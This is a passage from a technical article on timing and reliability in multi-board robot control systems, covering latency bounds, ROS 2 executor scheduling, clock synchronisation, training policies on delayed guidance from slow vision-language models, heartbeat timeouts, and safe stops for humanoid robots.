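On the direct path from camera processing to the fast policy, it crosses two:

58 + 9 + 1.5 + 2 = 70.5 ms

A robot hand moving at 1 metre a second travels about 31 centimetres during the longer delay and 7 during the shorter. If a child reaches for the same cup, then even with the shorter delay the hand can move 7 centimetres before the motors receive the first command that accounts for the child, and braking adds to that distance. The direct path does meet the 100-millisecond limit for the cup sliding along the counter.

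A designer can also use the sum to decide what to improve. On the longer path, periods account for 164 milliseconds, response times for 139.5 and links for 3. Halving the slow model's response time from 110 milliseconds saves 55. If the model then runs twice as often, that saves another 62.5. Moving all the modules to one board would save at most the 3 milliseconds on the links, and the modules might then slow each other down by competing for the processor.

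The calculation is valid only if every run starts on schedule and finishes before the next is due, and if each module reads the newest data. A queue of old images or a lost message breaks the last condition. Each consecutive lost image adds another 33 milliseconds to the delay.

The bound may also be far above the delays that occur in practice, because a delay reaches it only if every module hits its worst case in the same pass. Casini and colleagues describe a team that reorganised the software of a self-driving racing car, changing settings such as timer periods and the grouping of modules. The calculated bound fell by up to 50.2 percent, but the longest measured delay fell by 19.8 percent. Günzel, Chen and colleagues give a method that produces a tighter bound for periodic tasks, but it needs more information about each board's schedule.

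### How ROS 2 schedules callbacks

On a ROS 2 robot, a module's response time depends partly on the other work in its process. ROS 2 code consists largely of callbacks, functions that run when a message arrives or a timer expires. A component called the executor decides which one runs next. Casini and colleagues describe how the default version, which uses one thread, works:

1. The executor checks which callbacks are ready and puts them on a list called the wait set, with at most one run of each.
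2. It runs the timers on the list first, then the callbacks for topics, then those for services. Within each type, it follows the order in which the program created them.
3. It lets each callback finish before it starts the next.
4. When the list is empty, it checks again.

A callback that becomes ready just after a check therefore waits for everything on the current list, whatever its priority. Suppose the arm policy runs on a 5-millisecond timer and takes 4 milliseconds, and another callback in the same process takes 25 milliseconds to compress camera images for the log. Both are ready at time 0, so the policy runs until 4 milliseconds and the compression until 29. The timer was due at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, but the executor runs the policy once at 29 and skips the other four runs.

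The motor loop gets no new target from the policy during that gap. A vector that arrives just after time 0 waits until 29 ms and leaves the policy at 33 ms, although the table above allows only 9 ms for this step. The compression callback causes this delay without any crash, and it may have no other connection with the arm.

This description applies to the ROS 2 releases from Foxy (2020) to Iron. Casini and colleagues report that developers of the later Jazzy release were moving towards running callbacks in order of arrival, but that it was unclear whether the change would last. A team using a newer release should test its executor with one deliberately slow callback.

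### What can reduce the blocking

Casini and colleagues list several remedies and, for research code, the date of the last update as of October 2025.

| Remedy | Availability | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-threaded executor, with urgent callbacks in their own group | Standard ROS 2 | By default, all of a module's callbacks share one group and run one at a time |
| Events executor, which chooses again after every callback | Standard ROS 2 since 2023 | Runs callbacks in order of arrival, without priorities |
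| Events executor with priorities | Research code for the development version, updated March 2025 | Can't interrupt a running callback |
| Executors that let Linux interrupt one callback for another | Research code for the Foxy and Humble releases, updated in 2025 | Written for older releases |

The two standard options have the best support, but neither guarantees that an urgent callback runs on time. According to the survey, the multi-threaded executor can postpone a callback indefinitely when others in its group have higher priority. Researchers have proposed a correction and proved that it prevents such delays.

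Teper and colleagues wrote the version of the events executor with priorities. In this version, an urgent callback waits for at most one less urgent callback, and the standard response-time formulas apply. One of its two modes also requires each callback to take less time than the period of every other timer the executor handles, which a 25-millisecond compression callback can't do alongside a 5-millisecond policy. Moving the compression to a separate process is simpler, and the operating system can then give the arm policy priority.

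Studies disagree about whether changing the order of callbacks reduces delay. According to Casini and colleagues, one team ran topic callbacks before timers and reduced end-to-end delay by up to 40 percent. Another team gave topic callbacks priority in the self-driving software Autoware and found that delay increased. The effect probably depends on where the timers are in the chain, so a designer has to measure it.

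These executors schedule work on the main processor, but ROS 2 has no built-in way to share a graphics processor, so an urgent vision task can still wait behind the language model. In the PAAM system, callbacks send their requests to a server that handles the most urgent first. Its developers measured up to 91 percent less delay for critical chains.

Some designers accept a longer delay to make it more regular. In a method called latency shaping, one part of the system computes the result as soon as possible and another publishes it at a fixed time. The survey reports almost no jitter with this method. A constant delay is easier for the arm controller to correct and suits policies that learn to act on late data.

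### Why averages mislead

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 arm commands use data 60 milliseconds old and one uses data 400 milliseconds old. The late command raises the average age to only 60.3 milliseconds. But at 200 commands a second, a late command occurs every five seconds, and a hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 40 centimetres in 400 milliseconds.

High percentiles show rare long delays better. The 99th percentile is the delay that 99 percent of commands stay within. At 200 commands a second, an average of two commands exceed it every second, while one exceeds the 99.9th percentile every five seconds. Estimating the 99.99th percentile takes far more than 10,000 measurements, since only one in 10,000 lies beyond it.

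Delay percentiles for separate modules can't be added to get the percentile for the whole chain. If four modules each exceed their own 99th percentile independently, at least one does so in about 3.9 percent of passes. The engineer therefore has to measure the whole path as well. Lost messages need a separate count, because a message that never arrives has no delay to record, and leaving it out makes the delay figures look better.

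A report for the direct path might give a median delay of 44 milliseconds, a 99th percentile of 58, a 99.9th of 64 and a maximum of 69, from 7.2 million commands over ten hours at full load, with 12 lost images. These figures are invented to show the detail a reader needs. The report should also give the calculated bound of 70.5 milliseconds, since the longest delay in a test may not be the longest possible. It should state the longest run of late commands too, because a hundred in a row last half a second, while a hundred spread over an hour may do little harm.

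For some tasks, a designer can set a limit on the delay and a permitted probability of exceeding it. *Probabilistic Reaction Time Analysis* (Günzel, Ueter and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for calculating such guarantees when response times vary and runs sometimes fail. This may be enough for picking up a cup, where the robot can try again, but a command that keeps the robot from falling needs a worst-case limit.

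### Keeping the boards' clocks together

A delay measured between two boards includes any difference between their clocks:

measured delay = true delay + (receiver's clock − sender's clock)

If the clocks start together and one gains 20 microseconds a second, they differ by 72 milliseconds after an hour. That is more than the whole bound for the direct path, so setting the clocks once at start-up isn't enough.

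The Network Time Protocol (NTP) corrects them continually over an ordinary network. One board sends a request at time t₁ and receives the reply at t₄, by its own clock. The other receives the request at t₂ and replies at t₃, by its clock. The first board then estimates how far ahead the other clock is:

offset = ((t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)) ÷ 2

The formula is exact only if the request and reply take equally long. Suppose the clocks already agree, but the request queues behind camera images and takes 9 milliseconds while the reply takes 1. The estimated offset is (9 − 1) ÷ 2 = 4 milliseconds, and the first board moves its correct clock 4 milliseconds ahead. NTP software favours exchanges with short round trips, so a brief queue does little harm, but a link that is always busier in one direction can cause a lasting error. On a quiet wired network, NTP usually keeps clocks within about a millisecond.

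The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) also exchanges timed messages, but suitable network cards record the time as each packet enters or leaves, which excludes delays in the operating system. Switches that support PTP can also correct for the time they hold a packet. With the right hardware throughout, PTP can keep clocks within a microsecond of each other. On Linux, PTP often synchronises the clock in the network card, and a second program has to copy that time to the system clock. If that program isn't running, the ROS 2 timestamps drift apart even though the network cards' clocks stay synchronised.

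In the NTP example, a message that takes 1 millisecond to reach the first board appears to take 5, and a message going the other way appears to arrive 3 milliseconds before it was sent. An engineer will recognise the negative delay as a clock error, but may mistake the false 5 milliseconds for a slow network and replace a good cable. Adding the two measured delays cancels the clock error and gives the correct round-trip time of 2 milliseconds, but it doesn't show whether one direction is slower than the other.

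Synchronised clocks let a designer shorten the delay by aligning the modules' schedules. In the worked example, the slow model could start just as every fourth processed image arrives, 26 milliseconds after the camera begins taking that image. The model would then run every 132 milliseconds instead of every 125, but the longest delay would fall from 306.5 milliseconds to 280.5 because images would no longer wait for the model. The alignment is lost if synchronisation fails, so the robot should still be safe with the longer delay.

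### Measuring the delay

Timestamps in the messages give the total data age, and tracing shows what caused it. Tracing means recording the time of events inside the software, such as the start and end of each callback. An engineer can combine the two as follows:

1. Stamp each image with the time of exposure. Some camera drivers use the time when the image reaches the computer, which leaves out sensing.
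2. Copy that stamp unchanged into every result based on the image. The fast policy needs to pass on two stamps, one for its newest image and one for the image behind the slow model's vector.
3. When the motor loop issues a command, subtract both stamps from the current time and save the two ages.
4. Trace every board during the same run, and record how far apart the clocks are.
5. Run the robot for hours at full load, including logging and network traffic, with the power settings it will use in service.
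6. Match the longest delays with the traces to see whether the time went into queueing, computing, sending or waiting.
7. Check the result without using the boards' clocks. For example, film the cup and hand at 240 frames a second and count the frames between the cup's movement and the hand's response.

The film also includes the time the motor takes to move after it receives a command, which the timestamps leave out.

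Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022) present a widely used tracing tool in *ros2_tracing*. In one example, a callback in a simulated driving system was due every 100 milliseconds but once started 107.8 milliseconds after the previous run. They combined the ROS 2 trace with one from Linux and found that the callback's thread had waited 9.9 milliseconds for a processor while other programs were running. A recording of the messages would have shown the late output but not the cause.

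To measure how much delay tracing adds, Bédard and colleagues sent messages of 1 to 256 kibibytes between two modules on one computer, at 100 to 2,000 messages a second. They ran each combination for an hour with tracing off and an hour with every trace point on. Tracing added an average of 0.0033 milliseconds per message, and the middle half of the measurements lay between 0.0010 and 0.0056. Over the three links in the worked example, that comes to about 0.01 milliseconds out of 306.5.

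The test computer ran real-time Linux with power saving turned off, and a heavily loaded small board may do worse. Bédard and colleagues suggest tracing only some processes or using about half of the trace points in such cases. Their tool also records less from modules written in Python, because its trace points are in the C++ library and the layers beneath it. Many neural networks run from Python, so a team may have to add its own trace points around each model.

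Other tools build on this work. An extension of ros2_tracing can follow messages between computers, and CARET can detect messages that never arrived. TILDE publishes tracking messages while the robot runs and reports missed deadlines. These messages add traffic, but they let a team detect late data during normal use as well as in tests.

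## Training a fast module to act on late messages

A designer can shorten the delay between a slow model and a fast policy but can't remove it. The policy therefore acts on guidance based on an older image than the one it currently has, and ordinary training doesn't prepare it for this.

Developers usually train a fast policy on recorded demonstrations. For each moment in a recording, the slow model produces guidance from the camera image. The policy receives this guidance with the arm's position or image from the same moment, and learns to reproduce the operator's next movement. On the robot, the guidance arrives late, so the two inputs no longer match. The policy's image may show the hand next to the cup, while the guidance is still based on an earlier image in which the hand was 10 centimetres away.

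Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of old guidance in *Acting While Understanding*. They split UniVLA, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, into a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that produces movements. On LIBERO's long, multi-stage tasks, UniVLA succeeded 92.0 percent of the time when every output used fresh guidance. When the fast part reused old guidance without retraining, success fell to 85.2 percent.

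### Adding the delay during training

The most direct remedy is to train the policy on guidance that is as late as it will be on the robot. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, do it as follows:

1. Run both modules as they will run on the robot, and record the largest time difference between the image behind the guidance and the policy's own image.
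2. Divide that difference by the interval between images in the training data and round up. The result is the maximum delay, counted in images.
3. For each training example, pick a delay at random between zero and the maximum.
4. Give the slow model the image from that much earlier, and give the policy the current image and arm position.
5. Train the policy to reproduce the movement that followed the current moment.

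The first step is easy to get wrong because guidance keeps ageing after it arrives. Suppose a slow model takes 193 milliseconds per run and starts again immediately. Its guidance is 193 milliseconds old on arrival and almost 386 milliseconds old when the next result replaces it. With an image every 33 milliseconds, the maximum delay is 12 images. Counting only the model's computing time would give 6.

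Yan and colleagues pick delays of up to about one second in the same way. This alone raised UniVLA's success rate on the long tasks from 85.2 to 89.0 percent. They also gave the fast module a record of its own recent commands, so that it could estimate how far the movement had progressed. The success rate was 86.4 percent with the record alone and 91.2 percent with both changes. With 500 trials per version, the gap between 91.2 and 92.0 percent could easily be chance.

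Unlike DASH, *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026) also gives the policy the age of its guidance. *Think Like a Pilot* (2026) trains a drone's controller on guidance that is, for example, one or three seconds old.

Training on delayed demonstrations doesn't always help. *DelayOPSD* (2026) studied a related problem, in which the whole policy works from an old image. At a delay of ten steps, a small model called SmolVLA succeeded 70.2 percent of the time after this training and 70.4 percent without any measure against the delay. This is probably because expert demonstrations are smooth, so an old image and a current one lead to nearly the same prediction. The predictions differed much more when the policy was making its own mistakes. *DelayOPSD* therefore let the delayed policy act and trained it to match what the same policy would have done with the current image, which raised the success rate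 to 78.7 percent.

### What DASH measured

DASH, developed mainly at XPENG Robotics, pairs a slow vision-language model with a fast action network. The action network uses the slow model's latest internal results and has its own vision network to process current images. Wang and colleagues trained only the action network and its vision network.

They compared this with synchronous inference, in which each new output waits for the slow model and the action network to run in turn. In asynchronous inference, the two run independently and the action network uses the latest guidance. They ran the trials in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. RoboTwin normally pauses the simulated world while a model computes, which hides the effects of delay, so the team changed it to keep the world running during computation.

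| Slow model's parameters | Synchronous delay | DASH delay | Synchronous success | Split system, matched training | DASH, delayed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 103 ms | 50 ms | 64.5% | 61.8% | 65.5% |
| 2 billion | 132 ms | 50 ms | 66.4% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| 4 billion | 183 ms | 50 ms | 63.6% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 243 ms | 50 ms | 62.7% | 62.7% | 65.9% |

The DASH delay consists of 15 milliseconds to prepare the image and 35 for the action network. This delay stays the same as the slow model grows, because the slow model is no longer on that path, but the guidance still gets older. Splitting the system did not raise the success rate without delayed training, which added 3.2 to 7.2 percentage points.

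These gains are uncertain. Each success rate comes from 50 tasks with five trials each, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error. If the 250 trials are independent, the standard error is about 3 points for one rate and 4.3 points for the difference between two. Any one of the four gains could be due to chance. Their average is 4.4 points with a standard error of about 2.1, which is modest evidence that delayed training helps. The evidence for an advantage over synchronous inference, which averages 3.2 points, is weaker.

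The results also don't show that a larger slow model makes the robot perform better. DASH did best with the 4-billion-parameter model, but the differences between sizes could again be due to chance. Wang and colleagues describe their tasks as nearly static and expect larger benefits when objects move, but they haven't tested that yet.

DASH runs as three processes, and the paper doesn't say whether they ran on separate boards. A designer who puts both models on one graphics processor should measure the 50 milliseconds again, because the slow model could delay the action network.

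### Predicting movements ahead

A policy can also cover a delay by producing several future movements at once, called an action chunk, and storing them in a buffer. The robot carries out the stored movements while the policy computes the next chunk, as Libra-VLA's queue allows.

By the time a chunk arrives, its first movements are out of date. Suppose the policy takes 120 milliseconds to produce eight movements of 50 milliseconds each, with the first timed to begin when the image was taken. The first two have expired when the chunk arrives, so the robot should start 20 milliseconds into the third. If it started with the first, it would repeat motion the arm had already made.

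DASH discards the expired part of each new chunk and averages the rest with earlier chunks that cover the same moments. The chunks must line up exactly for this. If a new chunk arrives every 0.6 of a movement and the software rounds each interval up to 1, the robot plays the motion too fast. DASH avoids this by adding up the exact intervals. After the first chunk, it interpolates 0.6 of the way to the next movement. After the second, the total is 1.2, so it moves forward one movement and interpolates 0.2 of the way to the one after.

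On a real humanoid, DASH picked up an object and put it down in 23 of 24 attempts, compared with 16 of 24 for the synchronous system. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the synchronous system also used a simpler method of lining up the chunks. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to this difference, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of delayed training.

Some designs also give the policy the movements the robot will make or has made during the delay, so that the new chunk continues from them. *Action ControlNet* (2026) does this with a small added network, which avoids retraining the whole model.

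A buffer keeps the arm moving smoothly, but its stored actions don't reflect anything that happened after the image was taken. If someone moves the cup, the hand continues towards the old position until a new chunk replaces the stored one. A long buffer therefore has to be replaced often.

### Updating the guidance between runs

Instead of training the policy to tolerate old guidance, a designer can add a small network that estimates how the guidance has changed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Bridge*, run the slow model only every few steps. In between, the small network computes

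new guidance = previous guidance + predicted change

It predicts the change using the previous guidance, the robot's position, its last movement and some stored features of the scene. The version for π0.5 also receives features of the current image from a fast vision network.

Each estimate builds on the one before, so errors accumulate until the slow model runs again. To limit this, Liu and colleagues train the small network in two rounds. The first uses recordings in which the slow model ran at every step. In the second, the small network learns to correct its own errors by controlling the robot in simulation while the slow model supplies the correct answers.

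They tested this on LIBERO with π0.5 and with GR00T N1.6, a robot model from NVIDIA. Each success rate below covers 2,400 trials.

| Model | Slow model at every step | Old guidance reused | With Latent Bridge | Average time per step | Speed-up per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 96.6% | 34.3% | 94.5% | 90 → 49 ms | 1.73 times |
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 56.4% | 96.9% | 76 → 46 ms | 1.65 times |

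Reusing old guidance did far more damage here than in OpenHelix, whose fast policy has its own cameras and still worked with a vector up to 60 steps old. The action networks of GR00T and π0.5 receive images only through the slow model, so they have no current view when the guidance is old. Old guidance did much less damage to UniVLA, even though its fast part has no camera images either, so the damage also depends on the model and on how old the guidance gets.

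All the measurements used one data-centre graphics processor, on which the two models ran alternately. With π0.5, every fourth step still had to wait for the slow model and took 76 milliseconds, while the other steps took 36. The average fell to 46 milliseconds, but the longest delay didn't change. With two boards, the small network could run on the same board as the fast policy while the slow model ran on the other, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

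Latent Bridge also adds a part that engineers have to maintain. Each bridge fits only one trained version of the robot's model, and retraining a bridge takes two to four hours. A bridge trained on a different set of tasks scored 77.5 percent on the long tasks, compared with 92.5 percent for one trained on the long tasks.

### Publishing only finished updates

If the slow model writes its vector into shared memory while the policy is reading it, the policy may get half of the old vector and half of the new one. The first 256 numbers might describe the green cup and the rest the blue one. Training with delayed messages doesn't prepare a policy for this mixture, and the fault may be too brief to show up in a log.

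Yan and colleagues let the fast part read only results that the slow part has finished and released. Programmers often do this with three areas of memory:

1. The slow model writes its result, with the time of the image, into an area that no other program is using.
2. When the result is complete, the slow model exchanges this area with the one that holds the newest finished result. The exchange has to be a single operation that nothing can interrupt.
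3. At the start of each run, the policy exchanges its own area for the newest finished one, if there is a newer result, and uses it for the whole run.

With only two areas, the slow model could finish one result and start overwriting the other while the policy was still reading it.

The middleware between boards normally delivers a message only when all of it has arrived. However, a receiver can still mix old and new data if a designer splits one result over several messages. For example, DASH's action network uses results from four depths of the slow model. If these were sent separately, the network could combine two from one image with two from the next. They should share a message, or at least carry the same update number so that the receiver can wait for a full set.

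Yan and colleagues tested their system on two real robot arms, with the models on a server connected by Ethernet. The robots needed a command every 50 milliseconds, and communication took 10 to 15 milliseconds. UniVLA's fast part produced 35.6 outputs a second, or one every 28 milliseconds, which left enough time for the network. The fast part of π0.5 took about 51 milliseconds, which was too slow even without the communication delay, so the team didn't use it on the robots.

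The split version of UniVLA succeeded in 56 of 60 real trials, compared with 47 for the undivided version. In the LIBERO simulation, it did slightly worse than the undivided version, averaging 93.8 percent against 95.2 percent. The results probably differ because LIBERO normally pauses while a model computes, so the undivided version's slowness doesn't lower its score there.

### How often the slow model needs to run

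In *Fast-in-Slow*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how many steps a fast policy can take on each output from a slow model. The fast policy is the last few layers of the slow model, and it receives current images, depth data and the robot's position directly. They tried between one and eight fast steps per slow run on ten simulated tasks. Four steps per run gave the highest average success rate, 69 percent.

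A designer shouldn't copy that ratio directly. The team's hardware couldn't run the two parts in parallel, so the test covered the reuse of guidance but not the delay while the slow model produces it. On two boards, the guidance would already be old when the first of the four steps used it. The designer also has to convert the ratio into time, because four steps last 20 milliseconds at 200 steps a second but 200 milliseconds at 20 steps a second.

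The system's reported speed of 117.7 Hz is the rate of individual movements. The policy produces eight movements per output, so it responds to a new image only about 15 times a second.

Latent Bridge's results show that the best interval between runs of the slow model depends on the task. With π0.5, success stayed above 94 percent on three of the four LIBERO task sets when the slow model ran every eighth step. On the long tasks, success fell from 94.0 percent when it ran every step to 93.5 percent at every fourth step, 84.5 percent at every eighth and 77.0 percent at every twelfth. A test on short tasks alone would have missed most of this decline.

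### When the delay differs from training

A policy trained on one fixed delay, such as the offset Figure used for Helix, can learn to compensate for exactly that delay. Suppose the guidance gives the position of a cup sliding at 20 centimetres a second, and was always 200 milliseconds old in training. The policy may learn to aim 4 centimetres ahead of that position. If the delay on the robot is 400 milliseconds, the hand ends up 4 centimetres behind the cup. If a faster server cuts the delay to 50 milliseconds, the hand ends up 3 centimetres ahead of the cup. The robot misses in both cases because the fingers have a margin of only 2 centimetres.

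Delays also vary from moment to moment. *πR²* (2026) lists the graphics processor, its workload and the network between machines among the causes. Training on a range of delays helps, but the policy still needs the age of its guidance as an input to aim the right distance ahead, which could be 1 centimetre or 8. Measuring that age requires synchronised clocks on both boards.

The age of guidance must also be measured from the same starting point in training and on the robot. Yan and colleagues report an average guidance age of 164 milliseconds, although their slow part takes 319 milliseconds per run. The 164 milliseconds is about half the interval between updates, so it probably counts from when a result became available. Measured from when the image was taken, the average would be roughly 480 milliseconds. Their training included delays that long, but a designer who set the maximum training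 delay from the reported age would make it far too short.

### Sweeping the delay

An engineer can find out how much delay a policy tolerates by adding it on purpose:

1. Record the age of the guidance on the real robot at full load, counted from the image.
2. Hold each finished update for a set time before the policy can read it, and keep the world moving.
3. Repeat the same tasks with delays from the shortest possible to about twice the longest recorded.
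4. Do the same for the delay between the policy and the motors, because the robot may tolerate much less of it.
5. Replay the recorded delays in their original order, since several late updates in a row can do more harm than the same number spread out.
6. Include tasks in which objects move and the instruction changes.

*RAPAC-DP* (2026) includes a sweep of this kind on Kinetix, a set of simulated physics tasks. With a delay of four steps before its movements took effect, an ordinary policy kept 21.2 percent of its original performance. A version that accounted for the movements still waiting in the buffer kept 81.4 percent. The two performed almost equally without a delay, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference.

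At a success rate near 65 percent, an engineer needs about 1,400 trials at each delay to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 5 percentage points. Running that many trials is practical in simulation but rarely on a real robot, where a sweep of delays can detect only large drops.

A policy that passes the sweep may be making little use of its guidance. *UniFS* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose deeper layers update less often than its first ones. The model's success rate on one set of LIBERO tasks barely fell until the slowest layers updated 24 times less often than the fastest. The success rates don't show whether the slow layers hold information that stays valid for a long time, such as which object to pick up, or whether the fast layers can do these tasks almost alone.

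Training with delayed guidance could even teach a policy to ignore that guidance. Old guidance predicts the right movement less well than a current image does, so training pushes the policy to rely more on the image. In DASH, giving the action network its own vision network raised success from 55.0 to 69.5 percent, which shows how much current images contribute. Wang and colleagues don't report a test with the guidance removed or swapped.

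The engineer should therefore combine the sweep with the swap test for messages. If late guidance does no harm but swapped guidance changes the target, the policy is using information that goes out of date slowly. If neither changes anything, the slow model may not justify having its own board. A third test is to say "no, the blue one" halfway through a reach and time how long the hand keeps moving towards the green cup. That time includes the slow model's full delay, and training the policy to tolerate late guidance does not shorten that delay.

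## Detecting and surviving the failure of a board or link

Training can prepare a fast policy for late guidance, but the policy can't distinguish a late update from one that will never come. Another part of the robot has to decide when to stop waiting and what to do then.

### How each failure looks to the other modules

| Failure | Example | What the other modules receive | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
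| Crash | The vision board loses power | Nothing | A timeout |
| Hang | The vision program waits forever for the graphics processor | No results, though the middleware may still report it as alive | A progress counter |
| Slow board | An overheating processor halves its speed | Correct results that arrive late | A limit on data age |
| Lost link | A cable comes loose | Nothing, in either direction | A timeout on each side |
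| Split network | The link between two switches fails | Messages from some boards but not others | A comparison of which boards each one can reach |
| Repeated old data | The camera driver resends its last image | Messages on time with unchanged content | The image's number and exposure time |
| Plausible but wrong data | A knock turns the camera, and the cup position is off by 5 cm | Messages that look normal | A second sensor or a check of the outcome |

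When messages stop, the receiving board can't tell whether the sender has crashed, the link has broken or the reply is just slow. In *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026) trace a well-known limit of distributed computing to this problem. If messages can take any length of time and even one computer may crash, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the others will ever agree on a value. In practice, a designer has to assume a maximum delay and treat anything longer as a failure.

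A second connection, such as a CAN bus beside the Ethernet cable, helps engineers work out whether the board or the link failed. The arm should respond without waiting for that diagnosis, because it has no fresh cup positions in either case.

A split network can also leave two controllers in charge. Suppose a backup arm controller takes over whenever it stops receiving messages from the main one. If only the link between them has failed, both will send commands. The motor board can avoid following both by accepting commands from one controller at a time and switching only after that one has stopped sending.

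The middleware's own checks can miss a hung module. Lee and colleagues explain that DDS participants regularly confirm that they are present, while in Zenoh any message renews a session's lease. These checks normally cover a whole process rather than each module in it, so a stuck vision module can look alive because another module in that process, or a background thread of the middleware, is still sending messages.

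Wrong data is the hardest fault to detect. *BT-Agent* (2026), which tests AI agents that control robots, includes faults in which the robot reports that it has arrived when it is at the wrong viewpoint, or reports success when its finger has stopped short of a button. An agent can catch these faults only by checking the outcome, for example by looking at whether the button lit up.

### Availability with five boards

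Availability is the share of time a part works. Suppose the cup-fetching robot has separate boards for motors, vision, the slow model, memory and language. Each works 99.9 percent of the time, they fail independently, and the robot needs all five:

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995, or 99.5 percent

A year has 8,760 hours, so one board is down for about 9 hours a year and the five-board robot for about 44. A network switch with the same availability would raise the total to 52.

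Assuming that boards fail independently makes little difference to the result unless failures overlap a lot. If no two boards were ever down together, total downtime for the five boards would be 43.8 hours instead of 43.7. If they always failed together, it would be 8.8 hours. Overlapping failures therefore reduce downtime when a robot needs every board, but they are very harmful when one board is the backup for another.

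The robot may still do something useful, or at least stop safely, with only some of its boards:

| What the robot has to do | Boards it needs | Availability | Hours a year it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a cup on spoken request | All five | 99.5% | 43.7 |
| Deliver a cup it is already holding | Motor and vision | 99.8% | 17.5 |
| Stop and stand still | Motor | 99.9% | 8.8 |

These reduced modes exist only if someone has programmed and tested them. Even then, the robot spends as many hours unable to stop under control as a single-board robot with the same availability. Using separate boards reduces those hours only if the motor board is more reliable than a board that runs everything, which is plausible because the motor board's program is much simpler. If the motor board were available 99.99 percent of the time, the last figure in the table would fall to about 53 minutes.

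Availability also doesn't measure how long each failure lasts. A board that is down for one working day a year and a board that freezes for 3.6 seconds every hour both have an availability of about 99.9 percent. The yearly outage calls for a repair, but the hourly freezes could make a walking robot fall each time.

### Setting a heartbeat and a timeout

A heartbeat is a regular message that shows a module is still running, and a watchdog is a timer that acts when heartbeats stop arriving. The designer has to choose the interval between heartbeats and how many consecutive losses to tolerate:

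timeout = (losses tolerated + 1) × interval + allowance for jitter

Suppose the vision board sends a heartbeat every 20 milliseconds, with up to 10 milliseconds of jitter. To tolerate two losses in a row, the motor board needs a timeout of 3 × 20 + 10 = 70 milliseconds. If the link loses one message in a thousand, independently of the others, the options compare as follows:

| Losses tolerated in a row | Timeout | Distance a hand moves at 1 m/s before braking | Average time between false alarms |
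|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 ms | 3 cm | 20 seconds |
| 1 | 50 ms | 5 cm | 5.6 hours |
| 2 | 70 ms | 7 cm | 231 days |

If the hand then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it travels another 10 centimetres, for a total of 17. At half the speed, the total is 6 centimetres, so slowing the arm near people can help more than shortening the timeout.

On a wireless link, where losses come in bursts, false alarms would be far more frequent than in the table. A 300-millisecond burst of interference would trip the 70-millisecond timeout every time. The designer can lengthen the timeout and slow the arm, or accept that the robot will often pause.

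To reveal a hang, the heartbeat should carry the number and exposure time of the last image the vision module finished. At 30 images a second, a number that stays the same for more than 100 milliseconds means the module has missed about three images. If the number rises but the exposure time doesn't, the camera driver is probably resending an old image. If the driver puts a new time on each copy, comparing the pixels can still detect the fault, because sensor noise makes two separate photographs of a still scene slightly different.

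The watchdog should run on the board that has to act, because a watchdog on the vision board would stop when that board lost power. It should use its own clock to measure the time since the last heartbeat arrived, so that a difference between the boards' clocks can't trigger a false alarm or hide a failure.

### Slow detection or false alarms

Wang and colleagues used computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium to measure the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms. Three computers sent heartbeats to a fourth for 24 hours per setting. The team then replayed the recordings through ten detection methods, using many configurations of each.

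The table gives the best result any method achieved under moderate load, assuming the published rates are false alarms per second. The detection limit is the longest time a method may take to detect a crash.

| Detection limit | 10 heartbeats a second | 100 heartbeats a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 7 false alarms a second | One every 14 seconds |
| 200 ms | One every 21 seconds | One every 21 seconds |
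| 500 ms | One every 3 minutes | One every 2 minutes |
| 2,000 ms | One every 79 minutes | One every 34 minutes |

Sending heartbeats more often helped greatly when the time limit was 100 milliseconds, the same as the interval between the slower heartbeats. It brought little or no benefit when the limit was 200 milliseconds or more. A cable inside a robot should perform far better than the internet links in this test, so a designer should use the test's method to measure the gaps between heartbeats on the robot itself.

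Rare long gaps between heartbeats caused much of the trouble. At 100 heartbeats a second under moderate load, half of the gaps were about 10 milliseconds or shorter, and 99.9 percent were below 78 milliseconds, but the longest was 25 seconds. A recording under lighter load contained a gap of almost four minutes, although the computer had not crashed. No practical timeout could allow for a gap that long, so false alarms have to be harmless as well as rare.

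Many of the methods adjust their timeout to recent delays. One of them, 2W, uses both a short and a long history of delays, and was the best choice in 12 of 16 comparisons with a limit of 500 milliseconds. On a robot, an adjustable timeout needs a fixed maximum. Otherwise, a slowly worsening network would lengthen the timeout, and the hand would travel further before it stopped.

Other methods output a level of suspicion instead of a yes or no. The motor board could then slow the arm when suspicion is low and stop it when suspicion is high. A brief gap in messages would slow the robot but wouldn't interrupt the task.

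### Safe states

A safe state is the condition a robot enters when people can no longer trust it to continue. For a fixed factory arm, this usually means switching off the power and applying the brakes. The machinery standard EN 60204-1 calls the immediate removal of power Stop Category 0. In Category 1, the machine stops under power and then switches off. In Category 2, it stops and the power stays on.

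*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why cutting the power is not a safe way to stop a walking humanoid. Without power the robot falls, possibly onto someone. Its safe state is to stand still and balanced, which takes power, sensors and a working balance program. Stopping too abruptly can also make it fall, and a robot with one foot in the air has to put that foot down before it stops.

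A Siemens team built a work area for a Unitree G1 humanoid with a light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety controller that sends stop commands by radio. Messages normally took 30 to 39 milliseconds, and a watchdog triggered a stop after at most 192 milliseconds without a valid message. The team then broke the connection in four ways, three times each: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its cable and stopping the safety controller. In all twelve trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

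Twelve successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The balance program kept running during the trials, so they show that the robot can survive a lost link, but not whether it can survive losing the board that keeps it upright. The program that receives the stop command runs alongside the balance program on the robot's onboard computing hardware, so one hardware failure could disable both.

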